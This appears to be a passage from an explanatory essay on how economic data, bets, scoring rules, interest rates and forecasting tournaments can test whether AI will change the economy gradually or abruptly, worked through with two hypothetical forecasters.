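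At least three things could count as adoption, the loosest of which is having tried AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. The Census Bureau's latest figures show that a quarter of businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of those in computing and publishing.

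Daily use is much less common. In Gallup's survey, 16% used AI daily, under a third of the share who used it at all. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a tracker in which 41% of American workers used AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily.

On the continuity view, the most important change is the reorganisation of work around AI, which nobody measures well. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* summarises Census research in which two thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help staff with existing tasks. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly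 or not at all.

Colin would have expected roughly these figures, and Dana might have expected slightly more daily use. Suppose that in early 2025 Colin gave a 70% chance that fewer than one employee in five would use AI daily by now, and Dana gave 60%. Gallup's result would then favour Colin by only 1.2 to one.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think hours of use are the right measure, because Amazon transformed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. Its forecast depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. In mid 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The AI 2027 scenario had placed such contracts in late 2026. Their early arrival slightly favours the discontinuity view, although a contract is only the start of adoption.

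### Jobs

Narayanan uses radiology to show that AI can take over tasks without eliminating the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. According to Narayanan's slides, this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular skill. The case is a reason not to predict job losses from test scores, even accurate ones.

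So far few people have lost their jobs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than a million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that data centres have created 319,000 construction jobs beyond the normal trend, though many of these will end when the buildings are finished.

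Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stop hiring without laying anyone off. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the monthly figure was only about 1,200 in October, but that Goldman's analysts see a growing effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Young technology workers are more likely to be unemployed than others in their industry.

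Companies may also be waiting for a recession to replace workers with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman found firms have usually saved layoffs due to automation for recessions. If they do so again, low unemployment during an expansion is weaker evidence that AI can't replace workers. A wave of layoffs in the next recession would also be weak evidence of a sudden advance in AI, because companies might be responding to abilities that AI gained years earlier.

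HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Colin expected a figure like this because he thinks replacing workers takes a long time. Dana expected it too, because she thinks AI will first replace AI researchers, who are too few to affect national unemployment. But Colin would have given large job losses across many occupations a very low probability this soon, while Dana, who expects strong AGI within a few years, would have given them a somewhat higher one.

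### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centres creates work for builders and chipmakers, and using AI may let people produce more per hour. Growth from building ends when the building stops, and only growth from use shows that AI is making the economy more productive.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the AI buildout will cost an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications during their booms.

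Yet it has added little to American output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the present with a world in which spending on data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending was 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three quarters of it went on imports. An imported server adds to investment, but it also adds the same amount to imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. What remains is

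1.3% × 0.25 = 0.3%

which is also about the size of the effect in the full model. The rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These are increases in the level of GDP after two years, and not in its yearly growth rate.

A year earlier, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, had reported a much more dramatic figure: Furman's calculation that American growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. The calculation removed the investment but not the imports that went into it, so it exaggerated what the economy would have lost. It also ignored what people would otherwise have done with the money.

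Federal Reserve economists cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) estimate that spending on AI accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% annualised growth. That would raise GDP by about 0.2% over the quarter. Their definition of AI spending is broader than Furman's and includes software and power supplies.

Colin can easily explain the boom, because railways and the internet also attracted huge investments long before they paid off. But an investment boom larger than all of these was probably more likely on Dana's view, since some investors would pay more for a chance to own machines that can do most human work. If Dana had given such a boom a 30% chance and Colin 15%, it would be one bit of evidence for her view. It would mostly be evidence about what investors believe, and they may be wrong.

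There is little evidence on whether using AI raises economic growth. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to "harvest" their investments in AI. Brynjolfsson thinks productivity follows a J-shaped curve after a major invention. It dips or stagnates while firms spend time and money reorganising, then rises once the new methods work.

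Carollo and colleagues agree that productivity growth has picked up, but they think most of the increase began before generative AI spread. Furman sees a small gain from AI that is "debatable and not large". Even if Brynjolfsson is right, a rise after years of reorganisation fits the continuity view well, because the same thing happened with electricity in the 1920s. Productivity growth would have to far exceed that precedent to clearly favour Dana's view.

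### AI companies' revenue

Revenue measures how much people will pay for AI, and the AI Futures Project thinks this may be the simplest test of how much AI matters to them. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier.

Few companies of that size have ever grown so fast, and Colin's theory of slow adoption gave no reason to expect it. It is hard to say how much more likely this growth was on Dana's view, because a popular product can grow very quickly from a small base without changing the economy. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's sales would total $68 billion a year, which is still only about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of the customers are abroad.

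The next two years should be more informative. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue multiplies by

1.47⁴ = 4.7

in a year and by about 22 in two, which would take it to more than 4% of today's GDP. If companies need years to reorganise before they can make much use of AI, sales should fall far short of that. Sales on that scale by late 2028 would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion, unless most of the money came from other AI companies.

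### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economic growth may change in character before it speeds up. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked whether the American economy was nearing a point at which computing would make growth accelerate without limit. He defined this singularity, for practical purposes, as growth of more than 20% a year.

In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily firms can replace labour with "information capital" such as computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below one, scarce labour holds back growth however cheap computing becomes. If it stays above one, firms spend a growing share of their money on information capital. The economy then increasingly consists of machines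 that produce more machines, and growth accelerates. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages explode too, so a singularity need not bring falling wages.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. In 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of them, dropped the others and added new ones.

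| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear, since it was close to one | Dropped as too hard to estimate regularly |
| Faster productivity growth | No. Growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| A rising share of income going to owners of capital | Yes, but too slow to bring a singularity before about 2100 | Strong evidence |
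| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Yes, but a singularity is over 100 years away | Mild on two measures, strong on a third |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | No | Dropped until better data are available |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He got his dates by extending past trends in a straight line, but under the discontinuity view those trends will bend. His data also end around 2015, years before ChatGPT. His results are evidence against the view that the acceleration had already begun by then, but hardly against the view that it will come after AI automates research.

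The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators. In July 2026 the lab rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and found nothing decisive. The tracker compares each indicator with a range based on data up to 2019. A reading in the top fifth of the range counts as at least mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong. If nothing had changed, about 2.4 of the 12 would be at least mild by chance, including 0.6 that would be strong. The actual counts of six at least mild, including two strong, look high by comparison.

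But the lab builds the range as though every trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can reach the top of the range just by continuing to rise at its old pace. Both "strong" indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, continue upward trends that began long before generative AI. Growth in output and productivity, which is most relevant to the dispute, has not broken from its earlier trend.

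### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff provides a test based on output itself. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. These doublings require growth of about 19% and 100% a year, respectively. World output now grows about 2.8% a year, or 12% over four years, and doubles about every 25 years.

World output has usually followed Christiano's pattern, doubling over a given period only after it has doubled over a period four times as long. AI Impacts looked for exceptions and found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution fit the pattern.

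*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test, if it had little effect on the economy until shortly before it transformed everything. A reply to the essay considers a simple case in which AI can fully replace human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI was producing almost nothing, so the total was about equal to human output. Total output therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling.

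If AI output grows fivefold a year instead, the same model gives the opposite verdict. The table holds human output constant.

| Growth in total output | AI output triples yearly | AI output grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Three years before | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 5.3% |
| One year before | 50% | 25% |
| Year of the doubling | 100% | 100% |
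| All four earlier years together | 98% | 33% |

AI output grows at a steady rate in both columns, but by Christiano's definition the first column shows a slow takeoff and the second a fast one. The definition therefore measures how quickly the economy changes, not whether AI improves smoothly.

The test also produces a result very late. In the slow case, the four-year doubling is complete only after a year of 50% growth, just as the one-year doubling begins. In the fast case, nobody knows the answer until output has doubled in a year. A lower threshold would produce a result sooner, since growth passes 5% three years before the doubling year in the first column and two years before it in the second. However, a single year above 5% could also be a recovery from a recession.

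The test is least useful for Dana and Colin. If Colin is right, world output won't double in four years or in one, so the test will never produce a result. It was meant for disputes about how gradual or sudden a break would be, like the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### What a normal economy shows

Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, Thompson wrote that average GDP growth and unemployment below 5% seemed to fit the idea of AI as a normal technology. Both do fit it, because Narayanan and Kapoor told the AI 2027 team that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025.

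The difficulty is that their opponents mostly expected an ordinary economy too. Even Christiano, who expects economic signs well before the end, thought a run of very fast growth before 2045 unlikely. Suppose that in 2025 Colin gave a 98% chance that world growth would stay below 5% in 2026, and Dana gave 95%. The likelihood ratio is

0.98 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03

in Colin's favour. Someone who began with even odds would now give his view 50.8%.

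Many economists also think that ordinary figures are a poor guide to what comes next. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker shows no decisive change, but in July 2026 he helped to organise a statement, signed by sixteen Nobel laureates, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement was announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

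If economic growth stays ordinary, it will become stronger evidence against the discontinuity view as the dates in that view's forecasts pass. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Suppose Dana agrees and gives a 40% chance that world growth will be below 5% in every year up to 2030, while Colin gives 96%. Growth below 5% in all those years would favour Colin's view by 2.4 to one (96% to 40%), while growth of 5% or more in any of them would favour Dana's by 15 to one (60% to 4%).

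Dana could still explain away the first result by saying that research was automated later than she expected. To prevent this, she and Colin could forecast growth in the three years after an independent evaluator finds that AI has taken over the research at a leading company. Colin would then have to say how long he thinks obstacles outside the laboratory can hold back growth, and Dana would have to say how quickly she thinks AI can remove them.

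## Writing bets and scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Dana says that AI will transform research by 2028, and Colin says it will not. They may not disagree, because Dana may be thinking of a few AI companies that improve their models much faster than before, and Colin of the millions of other scientists who will still work much as they do now. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, call a claim like Dana's a proto-question, because its general meaning is clear but its wording is too loose to settle. Before Dana and Colin can bet on the claim or score their forecasts, they have to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide the answer.

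### From a claim to a question

Dana and Colin might settle on this question: "Before 1 January 2028, will METR publish an estimate that AI has at least tripled the overall speed of progress at a leading AI company?" In the earlier example, Dana gave such a finding a 40% chance and Colin gave it 5%. Small changes to the wording could lead them to make similar forecasts, and the question would then be useless to them.

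| Choice | Wording that removes the disagreement | Wording that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Whether researchers use AI (both expect yes) | How fast AI improves |
| Threshold | 1.2 times as fast (both yes) or 30 times (both no) | Three times as fast |
| Date | End of 2026 (both no) | End of 2027 |
| Source | National productivity figures (both expect little change so soon) | An evaluator who has seen the company's records |
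| Disputes | Cancel the question if either side objects | A judge whom both accept beforehand |

The answer can depend on the measure chosen. If the threshold is a threefold speed-up, the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would already settle the question as yes, but the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would leave it open. The deadline also needs to be precise, because "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

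The source needed to settle a question may also never be published. Suppose Dana and Colin both think METR has only an even chance of getting enough access to publish a figure. If publishing nothing counts as a "no", Dana's probability of a "yes" falls to 20% and Colin's to 2.5%. A "yes" would still favour Dana by eight to one, but a "no" would favour Colin by only 1.2 to one, down from 1.6. They could agree to cancel the question if METR publishes nothing, but a company could then force a cancellation by denying METR access.

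Experienced question writers make mistakes as well. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the forecasting site Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They built a system of AI agents that writes and checks questions, and estimate that about 4% of the system's questions need annulling. An expert reviewed 100 of these and found three with no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the necessary figures.

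Some terms are too vague for any source to settle a bet that uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that people may not recognize AGI even after someone has built it, partly because the concept is so imprecise. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who put little weight on test scores, could agree that a system had done all this and still deny that it was AGI.

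A bet can rely on a trusted judge instead of precise wording. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Caplan holds the continuity view, while Karnofsky expects drastic change, for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

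The bet between Caplan and Karnofsky measures output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so Caplan would count goods that AI systems made in space for their own purposes, even if statisticians left them out. Caplan decides whether output has plausibly crossed either threshold, and has named three possible replacements in case he dies or becomes incapacitated. These terms closely match what the two men disagree about, but they work only because Karnofsky trusts his opponent to be fair.

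### Brier scores and log scores

Forecasters who don't want to bet can score their probabilities instead. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. The table applies both to the question about METR, with logarithms to base 2.

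| | Dana (40%) | Colin (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Log score if it happens | −1.32 | −4.32 |
| Log score if it doesn't | −0.74 | −0.07 |

The difference between two log scores measures the strength of the evidence in bits. If the event happens, Dana's score is three bits better than Colin's, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of eight to one. If it doesn't, Colin's score is better by about two thirds of a bit.

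Both scores reward honesty. Suppose Dana believes 40% but says 60% to sound bolder. Her expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to

0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28

which is worse. The two scores differ most on unlikely events. If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1.00, hardly any difference. Their log scores differ by 6.6 bits, or a hundred to one. The log score therefore suits a dispute about events that one side thinks nearly impossible, though a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity and can never recover.

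A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a moderate forecast was good. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-judged 70% forecast from a poorly judged 60% one. If the true probability is 70% for every question, it takes about 107 independent questions, on average, for the log score to favour 70% over 60% by ten to one.

### One decade of metal prices

A precise question with an undisputed answer can still be a poor test. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would keep prices from rising in the long run. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials for a bet, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

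According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Simon and Ehrlich put $200 on each of five metals and agreed that after ten years the loser would pay the inflation-adjusted change in the value of the $1,000 basket. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper, and Ehrlich paid the $576 that the basket had lost. Many people have since treated the result as proof that resources are not running out.

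Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5%, but the 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for his side. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59% of the time. The ten-year periods overlap heavily, so the 98 results contain only about ten separate decades of evidence, but that is enough to show how much the outcome depended on the starting date. The outcome also depended on the bet's length. According to the Long Now Foundation, prices in 2011 were above their 1980 level, and Ehrlich would have won a thirty-year bet.

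Our World in Data judged each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that the two men would each have won about half the time. The basket itself may explain part of the difference. Suppose a metal's price either doubles or halves each decade, with equal chances. It has no upward trend, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. But someone who puts $100 into each of two such metals, moving independently, gains if both double and also if only one does:

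$200 + $50 = $250

The basket therefore rises three times out of four. Ehrlich could have won most of the bets with no metal becoming scarcer.

Our World in Data sides with Simon about the long run. The world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet prices have barely changed. Simon's original claim was also about the long run, but the bet covered only ten years, in which recessions, cartels and speculation could all move prices. If Simon's theory gave a price fall in the 1980s a 50% chance and Ehrlich's gave it 25%, the result favored Simon's theory by a factor of two, or one bit of evidence.

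A bet on the speed of AI research would have the same weakness. METR's figure for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so Dana and Colin should fix the baseline period in advance or average over several starting dates.

### When the winner can't enjoy the money

Karnofsky's bet has another problem. If he cared only about expected dollars, he would break even at a probability of

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 5,000) = 17%

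But if he wins because output has quadrupled, he will probably already be rich. At the present growth rate of about 2.8% a year, world output would be 1.7 times its 2024 level by 2044, so a fourfold rise would make the world 2.3 times as rich as it would otherwise be. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, and his own income keeps pace with output, the $5,000 is worth only about $2,170 to him. He then needs a 32% chance of winning to break even, so someone could turn the bet down and still think explosive growth quite likely.

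An ordinary bet on human extinction is worthless to the side that predicts it. Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. In the bet Caplan (2017) describes, he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

Suppose an optimist pays a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist must repay $300 after inflation in ten years if the world survives. If she values a dollar equally at either date, she breaks even when the chance of survival is

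100 ÷ 300 = 33%

She may accept the bet without putting the chance of catastrophe above 67%, the level its terms seem to imply. Suppose a bank would lend her $100 at 4% a year after inflation. She would owe the bank $148 if the world survived, and the debt wouldn't matter if it didn't. The loan is better for her than the bet whatever she thinks about AI. If she takes the bet anyway, she may be unable to borrow or may want the publicity. If the bet's repayment were only $148, it would be an ordinary loan, and we would learn nothing about her view of AI from her accepting it.

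Under Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Caplan had already described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since money invested at that rate would also double by 2030. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief. He had been joking about Caplan's perfect betting record and wanted that record on the side of the world surviving.

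In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) made the same offer to Greg Colburn, with $250 paid now for $500 in 2030. Doubling in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19%, which is harder to explain as ordinary borrowing. The terms still don't measure belief alone, because both sides also have to consider whether the loser will pay.

### Interest rates as forecasts

A person who expects either doom or enormous wealth can borrow and spend now. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. If many investors expected either outcome and acted on that belief, interest rates would rise.

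Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), sets out the theory:

1. People save until a dollar put aside is worth as much to them as a dollar spent now.
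2. An extra dollar matters less to a richer person. If people expect their consumption to grow at rate g, they need a higher return before they will save.
3. People also discount the future from impatience, and because they may not live to see it. Call this rate ρ.
4. The real interest rate r that balances saving and borrowing is then

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

where σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another.

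With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, because it adds to ρ. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them. Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

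Low interest rates in 2023 were good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they had dismissed the possibility. Suppose that growth either stays at 1% throughout the life of a 30-year bond or jumps to 30% after 20 years. If investors were sure of the jump, the formula would put the bond's average yield at nearly 12%. If they were unsure, the bond's price would be an average of its values in the two cases, and the bond is worth more if growth stays at 1%. A 10% chance of the jump therefore raises the yield only from 2% to 2.3%, and even a 50% chance raises it only to 4.1%.

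Growth may also fail to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection. If AI keeps inventing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay as valuable to them as before, and they would have no reason to save less. Uncertainty about future income also pushes rates down, because people save more as a precaution.

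Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. To test whether chance could explain this, they compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the fall was significant over the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = .039) but not over the 30 days on either side (p = .132).

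They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date had moved earlier (p = .007 for the shorter window) but did not change significantly around the other 13.

This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's own basic model implies that each release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30. Otherwise, investors came to think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations:

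- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save more of their money and so push rates down.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

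Economic models can predict that AI will raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households competing for wealth before AI arrives, and finds that this could push interest rates up well ahead of any breakthrough. In a 2026 model by the same economist, AI raises growth and lowers the rate on safe bonds. The effect may also depend on whether the AI model released is open or closed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, followed up an earlier version of the bond study and found that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of those that anyone can download.

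The bond results suggest that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, as Dana and Colin both do. To use bonds to test between their views, they would first have to agree on which way yields should move and by how much.

### Rewarding forecasts of other forecasts

Some questions won't be answered for decades, which is too long to wait to reward good forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

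Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that when forecasters are rewarded for giving the same answer, and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number for how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all write zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches a question thoroughly, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do the research too.

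Karger and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters scored on how well they predicted each other's forecasts were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. These forecasts could not be scored against outcomes, because no event could reveal how many people would have died under a different policy. The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people work as hard as scoring against real outcomes would, but it doesn't show that their forecasts about the distant future are right.

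The method fails when most of the other group share an error, because it rewards forecasters for repeating it. Suppose Colin's view is wrong, but 40 of the 50 people in the other group hold it and put the chance of explosive growth at 2%, while ten hold Dana's view and say 43%. The median is 2%, so Dana earns the largest prize by answering 2%, whatever she believes.

Karger and colleagues have an answer for information that only a few people hold. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is

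0.9^50 = 0.5%

But Dana and Colin have mostly read the same evidence and interpret it differently. A larger group won't help with that.

Forecasters can also predict a later forecast. Dana and Colin could each say today what the median Metaculus date for general AI will be on 1 January 2028, and they would know the result in a little over a year. If the forecasters of 2028 are well informed and unbiased, today's best guess at their forecast is also today's best guess at the truth. The evidence for this is indirect. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in the Metaculus date moved with changes in bond yields over the shorter window, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds (1 is perfect agreement). Over the longer window, the correlation fell to 0.22 and was no longer statistically significant. Forecasters and investors may be responding to the same real news or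 to the same excitement.

The forecasters of 2028 may also be swayed by whatever opinion is popular at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people, a reaction they thought unjustified. Someone paid in early 2025 to predict what people would think that autumn would have gained by foreseeing the disappointment, whether or not it was justified. Some forecasts also have little room left to rise. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95% since the autumn of 2023.

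Peer-prediction methods, a broader family that includes reciprocal scoring, judge each person's answer by comparing it with other people's. In the Bayesian truth serum, invented by Drazen Prelec, each person answers a question and also estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say that AI will break with the pattern of earlier technologies, but the panel had predicted 15%. Each person who said so earns

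log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 1

point. The other 70% lose about 0.3 points, because the panel had expected 85% to agree with them. The rule encourages people to admit to unpopular opinions, since those who hold an opinion usually think it more common than others do.

Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. They also cite Waggoner and Chen's theoretical result on simpler schemes, in which two people earn more the closer their answers are. These schemes reveal only what both people know and know the other knows. Rewarding honesty helps when people have a reason to hide their views, but Dana and Colin already say what they think. If the whole panel has overlooked the same bottleneck, every member can be rewarded for an honest answer that is wrong.

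In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues therefore propose these measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They suggest using the measures to judge long-range scenarios and the quality of questions and explanations, but acknowledge that the gains in knowledge might extend only one to five years ahead. The main safeguard against shared bias is to choose forecasters with good records, and those records come from questions that resolved quickly.

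## What forecasting records so far say about the long-term dispute

Choosing forecasters for their short-term records makes sense only if people who are right about next year are also more likely to be right about 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered evidence on this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, predicted both short-term events and the chance of a global catastrophe. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

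### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

Both groups underestimated what AI would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each had assigned to the actual results.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
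| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results are not independent, because they all followed from language models improving faster than expected. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to one. The true ratio is much lower, perhaps not far above the ratio for a single result. The results also show only that the experts predicted more accurately when AI would pass tests. Nobody in the tournament had to predict how fast AI would improve after automating its own research.

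The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

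Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 or more would normally have been significant, so there was probably no strong link between long-term views and accuracy on these questions.

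There could still be a link between long-term views and skill. A score on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck hides correlations. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in skill. If the reliability was 0.25 and the true correlation was 0.3, they would observe

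0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

which is on the edge of what the tournament could detect. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Few concerned AI. Dana and Colin would both have extended the trends on such questions and earned similar scores, whichever of them is right about 2040.

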